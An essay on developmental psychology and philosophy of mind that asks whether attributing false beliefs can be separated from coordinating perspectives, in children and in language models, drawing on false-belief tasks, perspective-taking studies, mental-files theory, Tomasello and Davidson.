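# Can False-Belief Attribution Be Separated from Perspective Coordination in Machines?

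## The two abilities and what it means to separate them

Theory of mind is the ability to ascribe mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone sees a woman searching through her purse and thinks that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and believes it is in there. Philosophers also call this ability folk psychology, and psychologists call it mindreading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* reserves the name "theory of mind" for the branch of cognitive science that studies the ability.

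*Deconstructing and reconstructing theory of mind* (2015) argues that researchers use the term "theory of mind" vaguely and inconsistently, and proposes breaking the construct down into more basic processes. One possible division is between false-belief attribution and perspective coordination, which children tend to master at around age four. False-belief attribution is saying that someone believes something the speaker thinks is false. Perspective coordination is holding two differing perspectives on the same thing at once and relating them to each other. A child who can say where a mistaken person will look for a hidden toy can usually also say that a picture looks upright from one side of the table and upside down from the other. It is not obvious why the two abilities should go together, since the picture task involves no false belief.

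### Max and his chocolate

Developmental psychologists took up the subject after 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in an article whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. The ability is hard to test because most everyday beliefs are true. If a man walks to the fridge because he believes the milk is there, and it is, an observer can predict the walk from the position of the milk without thinking about the man's beliefs. Predictions based on his beliefs differ from predictions based on the milk's position only when he is wrong about where the milk is.

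Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test for children on this point in 1983. *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026) retells it with a boy called Max (Maxi in the original), who puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is outside, his mother moves it to the green cupboard. Asked where Max will look when he comes back for his chocolate, most people over the age of four or five say the blue cupboard, while younger children say the green one. The younger children are not guessing, because with two cupboards a guesser would be right half the time, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that children everywhere start below chance and end above it, typically within the preschool years.

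Two years later Baron-Cohen (1985), working with Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, simplified the story so that children with autism could follow it. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, a second doll called Anne moves the marble to her own box, and then Sally returns. Twenty-three of 27 typically developing children and 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome answered correctly, but only 4 of 20 autistic children did. The Sally-Anne task became the standard form of the test.

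A right answer to the false-belief question proves little without a true-belief control, in which Max stays in the kitchen and watches his mother move the chocolate. The right answer is then the green cupboard. A child who says "blue" in both versions may be naming the place where the chocolate started, or the place that is now empty. To show that the answer depends on what Max saw, the child must say "blue" when he missed the move and "green" when he watched it.

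An easier version of the test showed why a true-belief version is needed for comparison. Rubio-Fernández and Geurts had children of about three and a half finish a similar story, in which a Duplo doll stored her bananas in one of two boxes and did not see them moved to the other. The experimenter did not ask where she would look or mention that she wanted the bananas. About 80% of the children moved the doll to the empty box, far more than pass the standard test at that age. Priewasser, Fowles and colleagues (2019), in *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl*, repeated the procedure with 73 children between 32 and 51 months old and also gave each child a true-belief version. Among the children who chose a box, 58% chose correctly in the false-belief version and 62% in the true-belief version, and neither figure differed reliably from chance. Only 24 children chose a box in both versions; six were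 right both times and six were wrong both times. A child who does not know what the doll wants may well send her to the empty box to put something else in it. Priewasser and colleagues therefore count an empty-box response as evidence of understanding only if the child also sends the doll to the full box when she has watched the transfer. For the standard story, they added questions about memory and fact (where did Max put the ball, where is it now, did he see his sister move it), so that children who had forgotten the plot would not be counted as failing to understand belief.

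Psychologists have described in at least three ways what a child who gets all of this right understands. According to Bloom and German (2000), the child understands that the mental state, not the state of the world, causes the action. For Baron-Cohen and his co-authors, the child must be aware that different people can have different beliefs about a situation. Wimmer and Perner required more than either, writing in the abstract of their paper, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reprints, that understanding a wrong belief requires explicit representation of its wrongness "in relation to one's own knowledge".

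These descriptions are not equivalent. A subject could predict that Max will walk to the blue cupboard from a record of what Max last saw, and so treat a state of Max as the cause of his action, without comparing that record with the chocolate's actual location. Wimmer and Perner's description includes the comparison, since the child has two views of where the same chocolate is and marks one as wrong. That sounds much like perspective coordination. A subject would answer "blue" under any of these descriptions, so the test cannot show which one is correct.

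The task is also narrower than its reputation suggests. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues describe its role over 35 years of research as the "gold standard", but point out that a full understanding of belief covers true beliefs as well as false ones. Apperly and colleagues worry that people agree on one answer only because the conventions of storytelling lead them to ignore other possibilities. For example, Max would look in the green cupboard if he knew that his mother always keeps food there.

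### Perspectives and their coordination

A perspective is a way of seeing or conceiving something, and perspectives on the same thing can differ between people or within one person. Two people who see different things through different windows have different views, but not yet different perspectives on the same thing. *Perspective-Taking and its Foundation in Joint Attention* (Moll and Meltzoff, 2011) starts from the claim that perspectives can differ only if they are perspectives on a shared object.

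Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder devised the oldest well-known test of perspective coordination. A child sits before a model of three mountains, each with its own landmark, such as snow or a hut. The experimenter places a doll at another position around the table and asks the child to pick the picture that shows what the doll sees. Four-year-olds tended to pick the picture of their own view, and children chose the doll's view reliably only at seven or eight. Piaget called the younger children's thinking egocentric and the later ability to keep more than one viewpoint in mind decentring. Later researchers found the display too complicated. When Helen Borke replaced the mountains with a toy farm and the doll with Grover from *Sesame Street*, who drove around the farm and stopped to look, even three-year-olds did well.

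John Flavell and his colleagues divided perspective-taking, which Piaget had treated as one ability, into two levels. Level 1 is judging whether another person can see a thing. In a 1974 experiment, an adult held up a card with, for example, a dog on the child's side and a cat on the adult's. The child had seen both sides beforehand, and most children from two and a half upwards could say what each of the two saw. Level 2 is judging how a thing that both people can see looks to the other person. To test this, the same researchers laid a drawing of a turtle flat on a table, so that the child saw it the right way up and the adult opposite saw it upside down. Children below about four and a half could describe how the turtle looked to them, but did not understand that it looked the other way up to the adult. In a later study the experimenters used the phrases "standing on its feet" and "lying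 on its back" instead, and three-year-olds did no better. The two answers in the card experiment are about different pictures, so a child can give both without seeming to contradict herself, whereas the two answers in the turtle experiment describe the same drawing and seem to exclude each other.

Robert Selman, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, applied the Piagetian idea to social situations such as quarrels and promises. In his best-known story, eight-year-old Holly has promised her father to stop climbing trees, and then meets a boy whose kitten is stuck in one. Selman asked children what Holly would do and how her father would react. The youngest tended to say that the father would be happy because he likes kittens, attributing their own liking for kittens to him. Selman described two strands in later development: children learn to tell their own perspective from other people's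 (differentiation) and to relate the perspectives to one another (integration). *Acts of Social Perspective Taking* (Diazgranados, Selman and Dionne, 2015) lists the resulting levels. At level 0 a child understands only their own perspective, and at level 1 they also understand that a second person has a distinct one. At level 2 the child understands that the second person can have a view of the child's own perspective. At level 3 they understand that a third person can have a view of the first two people's perspectives together, and at level 4 they can place their own perspective among many others.

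According to Selman, children first hold their own view and another person's view of them in mind together at about ten to twelve, several years after most of them can pass the turtle task. The two findings are consistent because the children in his studies had to relate whole outlooks, including values and reasons, and follow how each person regards the other. Perspective coordination in the minimal sense requires only one object, two different ways of seeing or conceiving it, and a subject who holds both and relates them.

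Even in this minimal sense, perspective coordination is more than Level 2 perspective-taking, as an experiment by Moll and Meltzoff shows. Children aged 36 months saw two objects of the same blue. An adult saw one of them through a yellow filter, which made it look green, and asked for "the green one". The children systematically chose the right object. In another version, they could place a blue object behind the filter to make it look green to the adult. Both tasks are Level 2 by the classic definition, yet the children managed them about a year and a half before children pass the turtle task. Moll and Meltzoff conclude that Level 2 covers two abilities: taking another person's perspective, which three-year-olds can do, and "confronting" two perspectives, which emerges at around four and a half. In the filter experiment, the children could ignore their own view because they never had to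 compare the adult's green with the blue they saw themselves.

The turtle drawing can be used to distinguish taking a perspective, switching between perspectives, and coordinating them. A child who is asked only how the turtle looks to the adult, and answers "upside down", has taken the adult's perspective but need not have considered any other. A child who correctly says how it looks to herself, then to the adult, then to herself again has switched between two perspectives, but may have considered only one at a time. Coordination requires using both together, for example to explain that the adult is not wrong to call the turtle upside down, that there is only one turtle on the table, and that the adult would see it as the child does by walking round the table. Someone who gives these answers has related the two views as views of one drawing.

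A child who switches easily between perspectives could pass the turtle task as psychologists usually give it, because the experimenter asks about each view separately and never asks how the two fit together. Moll and Meltzoff class the story of Max with the tasks that require confrontation, because Max's belief clashes with what the child knows. Yet the experimenter asks only where Max will look, which seems to be a question about one perspective, like the request for the green object. If three-year-olds can ignore their own view of the blue object, it is unclear why they cannot ignore their own knowledge of the green cupboard.

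### Four senses of "separable"

False-belief attribution and perspective coordination could be separable in four senses. They are separable in concept if a subject could have one without the other. Such a subject might, for example, understand that Max thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard without understanding that one thing can be seen or thought of in two ways. They are separable in acquisition if actual learners can gain one without the other. They are separable in processing if different mechanisms carry them out in a subject who has both. They are separable in scores if results on tests of one vary independently of results on tests of the other across some group of subjects.

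Showing that two abilities are separable in one sense settles little about the other senses, as pocket calculators illustrate. Adding is conceptually separable from multiplying, since many old adding machines could add but not multiply. But in a shop that sells only pocket calculators, customers can't acquire one function without the other. The processing may not be separate either, because a simple calculator may multiply by adding repeatedly on a single circuit. Its scores on the two operations can still diverge. An eight-digit display has room for the sum of 12,345 and 67,890 but not for their product, so a tester who used large numbers would find that the calculator adds well and multiplies badly. A different calculator might have a separate circuit for each operation but a single failing battery, so that its sums and products go wrong on the same days.

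Arguments about children often move from one sense of "separate" to another. Moll and Meltzoff observe that children begin to understand false beliefs, distinguish appearance from reality, accept two names for one animal ("bunny" and "rabbit") and succeed on the turtle task at about the same time, and they infer that these abilities are conceptually related. This inference from acquisition to concept may be sound, but the example of the customers in the calculator shop is a reason to ask for an independent argument. One such argument concerns mental files, which are stored representations of particular objects. Moll and Meltzoff also consider another interpretation of the filter experiment, that children understand visual perspectives before beliefs. This would undermine the idea of a common core, which they prefer to keep by dividing Level 2.

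Of the four, scores are the easiest to obtain and the hardest to interpret. Bloom and German point out that the standard false-belief task requires more than a grasp of belief. The child must also follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the object was and where it is now. According to Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2023), those who credit infants with an understanding of belief attribute younger children's failures to such demands and to the effort of holding back the obvious answer. Diazgranados and colleagues note that children recognise a sophisticated response in a list more easily than they produce one, so a child equally good at both abilities could score differently on a multiple-choice test of belief and an open-ended test of perspective.

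Each sense of separation also has two directions, because either ability might exist without the other. It is fairly easy to imagine someone coordinating perspectives without attributing false beliefs, because the turtle task requires perspective coordination but involves no error. The reverse is harder to imagine, because false-belief attribution, as Wimmer and Perner describe it, seems to include perspective coordination.

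In humans, the two abilities arrive at about the same age, and the question is whether that reflects a shared concept, a shared course of learning, shared machinery or merely shared demands of the tests. The same four senses apply to machines, but the evidence comes in a different order. A language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage, can answer questions about the story of Max in writing, and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) score it separately on "belief" and "perspective". Researchers therefore have scores from the start, but they have to establish by other means what the model acquired in training, which internal processes produce its answers, and whether it has either concept. A model might correctly say where Max will look and yet be unable to relate Max's view of the chocolate to anyone else's. The question is whether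 that happens, and whether it would mean that the model has one ability without the other or has only something that resembles the first.

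## Why ascribing a false belief may require a second perspective on the same thing

Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer devised the story of Max. Perner and various colleagues have since argued that nobody can understand Max's mistake without coordinating two perspectives on the chocolate.

1. A false belief conflicts with the view of the person who ascribes it.
2. Two views conflict only if they are about the same thing.
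3. So anyone who ascribes a false belief must represent both views, and must also represent that they are about the same thing.
4. Representing two differing views as views of the same thing is perspective coordination.

If all of this is right, coordinating perspectives is part of attributing a false belief, and no child or machine could attribute one without this ability. Perner supports the argument with a theory of how people store information about objects. The theory also predicts, surprisingly, that children learn to call one animal both "rabbit" and "bunny" at the age when they begin to understand Max's false belief.

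### Files on objects and files for Max

In philosophy, a mental file is a store of information that a person collects about one particular object. According to Recanati (2012), people refer to things through such files, and what a file is about depends on where its information came from, not on whether the information is correct. A file that lists the wrong cupboard for the chocolate is therefore still a file about that chocolate.

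People open a mental file when they see an object or hear about it, use the file to recognise the object later, and add to it as they learn more. Every file presents its object *as* something. Doherty and Perner (2020), in *Mental files*, give the example of a rubber cube with dots on each side. The cube is a poor eraser, because it smears pencil marks, but an excellent die. Someone who knows both uses has two files on the cube, with "not very good" on the eraser file and "excellent" on the die file. Doherty and Perner propose that only one file can track an object at any moment, because a speaker who switched between the files would confuse everyone by praising and condemning the same cube.

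A person can have two files on one object without knowing it. Suppose a shop clerk keeps one customer card for Miss Novak and another for Mrs Berger, who is the same woman after her wedding. When the clerk finds out, he can throw one card away and lose whatever was only on it, copy everything onto a single card, or write a cross-reference on each. The cross-reference corresponds to what the theory calls linking. Linking marks two files as being about the same object, so that information in either is available from the other, and keeps both ways of thinking about the object.

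In *Mental Files in Development*, Perner and Leahy (2015) propose that an observer who has her own file on Max's chocolate opens a second one for Max's view of it, which they call a vicarious file. The vicarious file contains "in the blue cupboard". The observer could instead add the note "Max thinks this is in the blue cupboard" to her own file. Perner and Leahy prefer the vicarious file because we understand other people by taking their perspective and applying our own reasoning to it, which is easier if their view has the same format as ours.

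The observer records everything she learns about the chocolate in her own file, but only what Max has seen or heard in his. Perner and Leahy suggest a convenient default, by which she also adds her own information to Max's file unless she has evidence that he lacks it. Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017), in *Mental files theory of mind*, add that the observer opens a file for Max when he sees the object or hears someone mention it.

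If an ordinary cross-reference let information flow freely between Max's file and the observer's own, "in the blue cupboard" would end up on the observer's file, and she would lose track of where the chocolate really is. Perner and Leahy therefore adopt Recanati's distinction between horizontal links, which connect a person's own files and let all information through, and vertical links, which connect her files with those she keeps for someone else. A vertical link indicates that the two files are about the same object, but it lets information from Max's file through only when prefixed with "Max believes that".

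### The chocolate story with and without the link

Suppose a five-year-old hears the story. When Max puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard, she enters "blue cupboard" in her own file and in the file she keeps for Max, and links the two. While Max is out playing, his mother moves the chocolate. The girl changes her own file to "green cupboard" but leaves Max's alone, because he did not see the move. Then the experimenter asks where Max will look for his chocolate. The words "his chocolate" bring up her own file, and she follows the link to Max's and reasons from it as she would from her own. If the chocolate is in the blue cupboard, anyone who wants it has good reason to go there, so she answers "blue". Because the link marks both files as being about the same chocolate, she can also say that Max is wrong about it.

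Suppose a three-year-old hears the same story and makes the same entries, but cannot link the files. "His chocolate" leads him to his own file, where the location is "green cupboard", and he cannot get from there to Max's. He therefore answers "green", based on the only location available to him. This would explain why children his age do worse than chance.

The boy can still use the unlinked file. If something happens to bring up Max's file instead, he will reason from it and expect Max at the blue cupboard. Doherty and Perner use this to explain why many children of about three look towards where Max left his chocolate while giving the wrong answer aloud. They call this use of Max's file haphazard. It lifts children above chance in some tests but doesn't let a child deliberately choose Max's view as an alternative to his own.

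Perner and Leahy had earlier held that younger children cannot form the file for Max at all. The revision fits the looking data better, but it weakens the argument. If an unlinked file can produce a correct expectation, the subject need not represent that two views are about the same thing. Even without a link, a subject who consulted Max's file whenever a question mentioned Max would answer "blue" as reliably as the five-year-old. She would only be unable to say that Max is wrong about the same chocolate she knows is in the green cupboard.

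The question's wording may also explain why three-year-olds can ignore their own view in Moll and Meltzoff's filter experiment but not in the story of Max. The adult's words "the green one" fit only her view of the blue object, but "his chocolate" fits the child's own file as well as Max's, so nothing in the wording directs the child away from what he knows.

### Rabbit and bunny

Martin Doherty and Perner devised the naming game in the 1990s. The experimenter first checks the child's vocabulary with a sheet of drawings that includes a single rabbit, asking the child to point to "the rabbit" and later to "the bunny". Then the experimenter introduces Tony, who will say what things are, and a puppet, who wants to play but does not want to say the same as Tony. The experimenter demonstrates that if Tony calls the animal a rabbit, the puppet could call it a bunny, since it is both. On the test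 trials, Tony names a picture and the child has to help the puppet by saying what the puppet could call it. Four-year-olds typically give the other name, but three-year-olds typically repeat Tony's, even though they have just shown that they know both words.

Nobody in this game is mistaken, so its connection with Max is not obvious. The theory connects them through the way names open files. If someone points at a dancing bear and says "This is a lovely bear", and then "This is a lovely tango", the gesture is the same but the speaker means two different things. So a listener does well to open a new file for each new noun and then work out whether the two files have the same object. A child who cannot link files never completes the second step. When Tony says "rabbit", she thinks of the drawing through her rabbit file and cannot reach the information that it is also a bunny, so for her it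 can only be a rabbit.

If the same inability to link files keeps children from understanding Max's false belief, they should overcome both difficulties at about the same time. Children who pass one test do tend to pass the other.

Difficulty holding back a word they have just heard does not explain why children repeat Tony's word. Perner, Stummer and colleagues (2002), in *Theory of mind finds its Piagetian perspective*, tested this by playing the game with colours as well. The experimenter shows, for example, a flower with red petals and a green stem, says "red", and asks for the other colour. Three-year-olds find this easy, although it demands just as much restraint. Perner and Leahy attribute the difference to "red" and "green" being properties on a single flower file, whereas "rabbit" and "bunny" head two files. Failure to think of the second word in time does not fully explain the difficulty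 either, because younger children also have trouble when the puppet supplies the second name and they only have to judge whether it has played by the rules.

Perner and Leahy also report a test of a prediction from an earlier version of the theory. An experimenter and a child try keys from a large set to find out which box each one opens. One key opens the yellow box, and the experimenter puts a yellow sticker on it. She then takes out what looks like a new key but is the same one with the sticker facing down. It opens the green box, and she puts a green sticker on the visible side. Next she pretends to notice the yellow sticker, shows the child both sides and says that the yellow key is the same as the green key. With the green side up, children readily agreed that the key would open the green box. Those who failed the false-belief task tended to deny that it would open the yellow one, as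 one would expect if they kept two files on the key and could not get from one to the other. The result is impressive because the key task involves only the child's own view.

### Weak points in the argument

To ascribe a false belief is, by definition, to ascribe a belief that conflicts with one's own view. A neighbour who doesn't know where the chocolate is can say that Max thinks it is in the blue cupboard. Even if Max is wrong, she isn't ascribing a false belief, because she has no view of her own about where the chocolate is.

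The claim that views conflict only if they are about the same thing is nearly as safe. If Max thinks his chocolate is in the blue cupboard and his sister thinks hers is in the green one, they do not disagree. Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, give a less obvious example. Getting wet is unpleasant for Max but pleasant for Millie, who is a frog, and this is not a disagreement either, since each fact concerns a different individual. Beliefs in things that do not exist are harder to fit to the claim. If a girl thinks there is a monster in her wardrobe and her father thinks there is not, they disagree, but there is no monster for both to have a file on. They share the wardrobe, or the question whether anything is hiding in it. The claim can still hold if "thing" covers places and questions as well as objects, but then a link between two files on one object describes only errors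 like Max's.

The weakest step is the one from there to what the ascriber must represent. While the clerk believed that Miss Novak and Mrs Berger were two people, their cards may well have carried different addresses, and the clerk would not have known that they conflicted. Similarly, someone can hold both Max's view and her own, and the two can conflict, without her representing that they are about the same chocolate. Perner and Leahy answer that she would not have represented a belief adequately, because that requires understanding that the chocolate Max thinks is in one cupboard is the same chocolate that is in the other. They contrast this with pretend play, where a child who treats a Lego brick as a bar of chocolate may need two files on the brick but no link between them.

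This is a reasonable account of what it takes to see Max's belief as wrong, and it matches Wimmer and Perner's 1983 description. But a subject can say "blue" without seeing the belief as wrong, so the argument applies to subjects who grasp Max's error, not to everyone who passes the test.

The case would also be weaker if the observer stored Max's view in another way. If she attached the note that Perner and Leahy reject ("Max thinks this is in the blue cupboard") to her file for the chocolate, she would need no link to connect his belief with the right object. Kovács (2015), in *Belief Files in Theory of Mind Reasoning*, proposes that people use files for beliefs from early infancy. *Spontaneous attribution of underspecified belief of social partners facilitates processing shared information* describes the proposal as one in which an observer opens a permanent file for a person as a holder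 of beliefs and may fill in the content only later. With files organised by person, she could record where Max last saw his chocolate without comparing that place with where it is now. Both alternatives allow for belief attribution, but neither explains why children master it at the same time as the naming game. The case for Perner's version therefore depends largely on how closely children's performance on the two tasks correlates.

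Finally, linking may not be a single ability. Information has to pass freely between the "rabbit" and "bunny" files, but most of it has to be kept from passing between Max's file and one's own. Perner, Huemer and Leahy (2015), in *Mental files and belief*, assume that children become able to make both kinds of link at around four. The assumption fits the data, but it does not follow from the idea of a link. A learner might be able to link her own files well before she can keep someone else's errors out of them. Even after children can make both kinds of link, they struggle for roughly two more years with aspectuality, the fact that a person can believe something of an object under one description and not under another.

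### How to get from Max's view to his next move

Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several ways of getting from a file that reads "blue cupboard" to a prediction, and these differ in how much perspective-taking they require. *The practical other* (Perner, Priewasser and Roessler, 2018) compares the main ones.

According to theory theory, people predict actions from general laws about minds. For example, people who do not see a thing moved think it is still where it was, and people who want something go where they think it is. An observer can apply these laws to predict that Max will go to the blue cupboard. She needs to know that he missed the move, but she never has to look at the chocolate from his point of view or compare that view with hers. If this is how people do it, they can predict Max's action without coordinating perspectives. Perner and colleagues object that such laws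 leave out what is special about actions. We see the point of Max's going to the blue cupboard, whereas we merely expect a ball to roll downhill.

Simulation theory holds that the observer imagines being in Max's situation, lets her mind respond to the imagined facts, and ascribes the result to Max. This requires taking his perspective, though she may set her own aside while imagining. Perner and colleagues doubt that people do this routinely. Someone who walks through a dark park imagining a sinister pursuer may well start to hurry, but she knows that her imagination is responsible, so it seems unlikely that we imagine ourselves in other people's situations all day without noticing.

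Perner and colleagues prefer a view they call teleology, on which we understand actions by the good reasons for them. These reasons are ordinarily facts about the world, not states of mind. If you are hungry and the cafeteria has food, anyone who knows these facts can see that you have good reason to go there. On this view, three-year-olds reason only in this way. It would be good for Max to have his chocolate, and the chocolate is in the green cupboard, so they conclude that he should go there and therefore will. Older children reason in the same way but start from the supposition, taken from their record of what Max has witnessed, that the chocolate is still in the blue cupboard. On that supposition, Max would have good reason to look there.

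Teleology suits Perner's argument better than rival accounts do, because its reasoning already involves two views of the same object. The child supposes that the chocolate is in one place while knowing that it is in another, and she has to treat the supposition as contrary to fact.

It also predicts that children should fail to work out a false belief whenever they would fail the corresponding question about what would have happened. Perner and colleagues cite a set of stories in which a mother puts sweets on a high or a low shelf. Her tall son can reach both shelves, but her small daughter can reach only the low one. Each child takes any sweets they can reach to their own room. In the difficult story, the sweets are on the high shelf and the boy takes them. Asked where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead, most seven- and eight-year-olds say in the girl's room, although they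 would still be on the shelf. Most children do not get this right until about 14. Brian Leahy, Eva Rafetseder and Perner then added a mistake to the story. The boy stoops on the way back to his room, and his mother mistakes him for the girl. Asked where the mother thinks the sweets are, children again tend to say the girl's room, although the mother knows that her daughter cannot reach the high shelf. In an easier pair of stories, children did well on both questions.

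Perner and colleagues count this against simulation, because a child who put herself in the mother's place would remember that the girl cannot reach and would give the right answer. A defender of simulation could reply that the child's knowledge that the sweets have left the shelf affects the scene she imagines, and that this would make her answer both questions wrongly. The parallel still counts in favour of teleology, because teleology predicted it.

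### Jacob's objections

In *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?* (Cognition and Culture, 2019), the philosopher Pierre Jacob makes two objections to teleology. The first is that a fact can justify an action, but only a mental state can cause one. The chocolate's location cannot make Max go anywhere unless he represents it, so it is doubtful that an explanation that mentions only facts is causal. In an earlier paper, Perner and Roessler had suggested that one fact causally explains another if the second would not have held without the first. Jacob replies that mathematical facts also depend on one another in this way, and nobody thinks that one of them causes another.

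Jacob seems to be right about mathematics, but the objection only slightly weakens the teleological account, because teleology describes how children make sense of actions, and children's explanations may well leave out some of the causes. Roessler and Perner note that toddlers know they can influence people from a distance by pointing and talking. If you draw someone's attention to an amazing object and she keeps looking at it, the object's appearance is enough to make sense of her looking.

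Jacob's other objection is that the experimenter asks where Max *will* look, not why he looked there. Reasons help to explain a failed search or justify an answer, but a child might predict the search without thinking about reasons. Perner and colleagues had already tried to connect reasons to predictions by assuming that people will do what they have good reason to do, provided they are able to and have access to the relevant facts. Jacob answers that they must then hold that predicting and explaining are the same task for young children, and that young children are insensitive to the difference between actions that succeed and actions that fail. Jacob thinks nobody has yet shown either. The objection matters for Perner's argument because, if children can predict the search without thinking about reasons, a correct prediction is no sign that they have reasoned within Max's perspective.

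Perner and two colleagues debated a related point with Jacob in 2017, in the comments on Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* They disagreed about an experiment with 18-month-olds in which a man puts a toy in one of two boxes, someone moves it to the other box while he is away, and he comes back and struggles to open the empty one. The toddlers tend to open the full box for him, but if he watched the move, they help him open the empty one. Jacob asked how they could recognise the man's error without representing his false belief. Perner and his colleagues replied that the toddlers assume he has come back for his toy, and that going to the empty box is an error simply because the toy is not there. Jacob was not persuaded because he thought the toddlers could not know the man wanted the toy without first ascribing the false belief to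 him. Whoever is right about toddlers, an observer could in principle see that an action will fail by comparing it with its goal and the facts, without considering how things seem to the person acting.

### Perner's 2025 book

In *Mental Files in Perspective* (2025), Perner argues that an understanding of perspective cuts across naive physics, naive biology and folk psychology, both in development and in the brain. Psychologists mostly suppose that children learn about these domains separately. He concludes that folk psychology cannot be one uniform theory, because the parts that are sensitive to differences of perspective should be grouped separately from the rest. The abstract of his Salzburg talk that autumn, *Mental Files* (Perner, 2025), lists false beliefs, identity statements and misleading direction signs among the tasks that depend on having several files for one object. On this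 account, social intelligence can develop from the basic ability to keep track of objects.

If Perner is right, desires should be easy for young children to understand only when nobody's goals clash, and the main division is not the one often drawn between desires, understood early, and beliefs, understood later. Beate Priewasser, Roessler and Perner tested this in 2013 with a game in which three children throw dice and race to fill a stack with beads, which they may take from a common supply or from another player. Taking another player's beads, or poaching, makes little sense to a child who thinks of goals as simply good or bad, because it cannot be good both for a stack to grow and for it to shrink. Children who passed the false-belief task made two and a half times as many poaching moves as those who failed. Children who pass also tend to be older and may simply be better at games, but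 the standard view that children understand desires before beliefs gives no reason to expect a connection between poaching and passing the false-belief task.

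## The argument that belief is understood through disagreement with others

Perner explains the understanding of belief by how a single child stores information about objects. The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks that no theory about a single mind can explain it. In *How children come to understand false beliefs* (2018), he notes that children pass the standard task at four or five, yet some experiments suggest that infants and even apes have some grasp of false beliefs. He proposes that children construct the idea of belief with other people, by attending to the same things, talking about them and sometimes disagreeing. He uses the term "shared intentionality" for the skills and motives behind this, which he considers unique to humans.

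### From a shared apple to an objective view

*The SocialAI school* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) describes Tomasello's developmental sequence for AI researchers. Six-month-olds follow another person's gaze, but deal with only one perspective at a time. Joint attention begins at about nine months, when infant and adult attend to the same thing and both know they are doing so together. At two to three years, children can also share attention to what people say about things, and their views now sometimes conflict openly with other people's, for example over where an object is. Children resolve such conflicts by forming an "objective" perspective, which belongs to nobody in particular, and coordinating the other perspectives with it.

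O'Madagain and Tomasello (2021) explain that joint attention helps a child tell what another person is reacting to. Suppose a girl and her father are both looking at an apple. It looks good to her, but he grimaces. Because she knows he is attending to the apple, she can tell that the grimace is about it, even if it had never occurred to her that anyone could dislike apples. If she did not know what he was attending to, the grimace could, as far as she could tell, be from a toothache.

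The girl can leave this difference unresolved, since he may hate apples while she likes them. Disagreements about facts are harder to leave unresolved. If a boy says that the ball is under the bed and his sister says that it is in the garden, they cannot both be right, and when they look, they find the ball in one place regardless of what either of them said. The boy can learn from this to distinguish what he thinks, what she thinks and where the ball is. *The Ontogenetic Foundations of Epistemic Norms* (2020) describes the concept of belief as providing this distinction between individual perspectives and an objective reality.

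On this view, nobody can understand belief before coordinating perspectives. To think that Max is wrong, a child must compare his view with how things are, and she gets the idea of how things are by reconciling conflicting views. Perner holds that coordination is part of attributing a false belief. Tomasello adds that children acquire the concept of belief *by* coordinating perspectives.

It is less clear how much coordination has to come first. Joint attention gives an infant two views of one object years before she passes the false-belief task, but she does not have to settle any conflict between them. On Tomasello's account, children start relating conflicting views when they form the objective perspective, which seems to be the same step as coming to understand belief. Coordination in the full sense may therefore, on this account, develop at the same time as the understanding of belief.

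It is also unclear how disagreement can teach a child what a belief is. To notice that his sister disagrees with him, the boy apparently has to understand that she believes the ball is somewhere he thinks it is not, which is already false-belief attribution. A defender of Tomasello could answer that at first the boy merely hears two sentences that cannot both guide his search, so he has to choose between the bed and the garden. He would come to see the sentences as what two people think only later. That seems possible, but then he learns from disagreements before he understands that they are disagreements.

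### Davidson's argument from error

The philosopher Donald Davidson had connected belief with communication much earlier, in "Rational Animals" (1982). He argued that a creature without language has no beliefs, because having a belief requires having the concept of belief, and having that concept requires language. The claim that belief requires the concept is hard to accept if the false-belief task measures that concept, since three-year-olds who fail the task would then have no beliefs. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, also considers weaker readings, including one in which the concept is only a conception of objective reality.

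The argument about the concept does not depend on that claim. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, reconstructs it in numbered steps, which come to roughly this:

1. To have the concept of belief, one must have the concept of error, and so the idea that things are a certain way whatever anyone believes.
2. A creature has the concept of error only if its experience and behaviour give it scope to apply the concept.
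3. It has such scope only if it shares a language with another creature and communicates, or has communicated, with it.
4. So only creatures that communicate, or have done so, have the concept of belief.

Davidson supports the first premise with an example. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. A simpler creature might be startled, but he can be surprised only if he notices a contrast between what he believed and what he now finds. He comes to believe that his earlier belief was false, which requires the idea of a reality that does not depend on his beliefs.

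Davidson offers an analogy with surveying for the third premise. Someone bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but not its distance. With freedom to move, that person could take the direction from two points and calculate the distance using the length of the line between them. Davidson suggests that two creatures responding to the same object are like the two points, and that language is the line between them. Their views may differ, which gives them a use for the idea that a view can be wrong.

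This premise is the weakest, as Davidson almost admitted. He said he needed to show that there is no other way to get the contrast between belief and truth, then wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He added that he had no idea how else anyone could get that contrast.

Ludwig suggests that a thinker could apply the concept of error without anyone to talk to, because she can have two perspectives on the same scene at different times. For example, a walker sees a man standing on a hillside and goes towards him. Two minutes later she is closer and sees only a small, withered tree. She also believes that men do not turn into trees and that trees do not spring up in minutes, so she has to give up one of her beliefs, most obviously that she saw a man. Ludwig adds that even if a second creature were necessary, it might not need language, since people readily say that a dog barking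 up the wrong tree thinks the squirrel is there.

Davidson's own example seems to help Ludwig, since the man with the empty pocket is alone. Davidson could reply that the man already has the concept of error, having learned it among other people, and that a creature without it would simply stop expecting a coin. The walker could likewise replace "man" with "tree" without any thought of error. But the same can happen when other people are involved. A child who hears that the ball is in the garden can replace "under the bed" with "in the garden" without thinking that anyone was wrong. If replacing one view with another does not show a grasp of error when a person is alone, it does not show it when the new view comes from someone else.

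A second person may still make the contrast easier to notice. The walker no longer holds her earlier view once she sees the tree, whereas a sister who is sure about the garden keeps saying so. This would be a reason to expect children to learn about error from disagreement, as Tomasello proposes, but it would not show that they could learn about it only that way.

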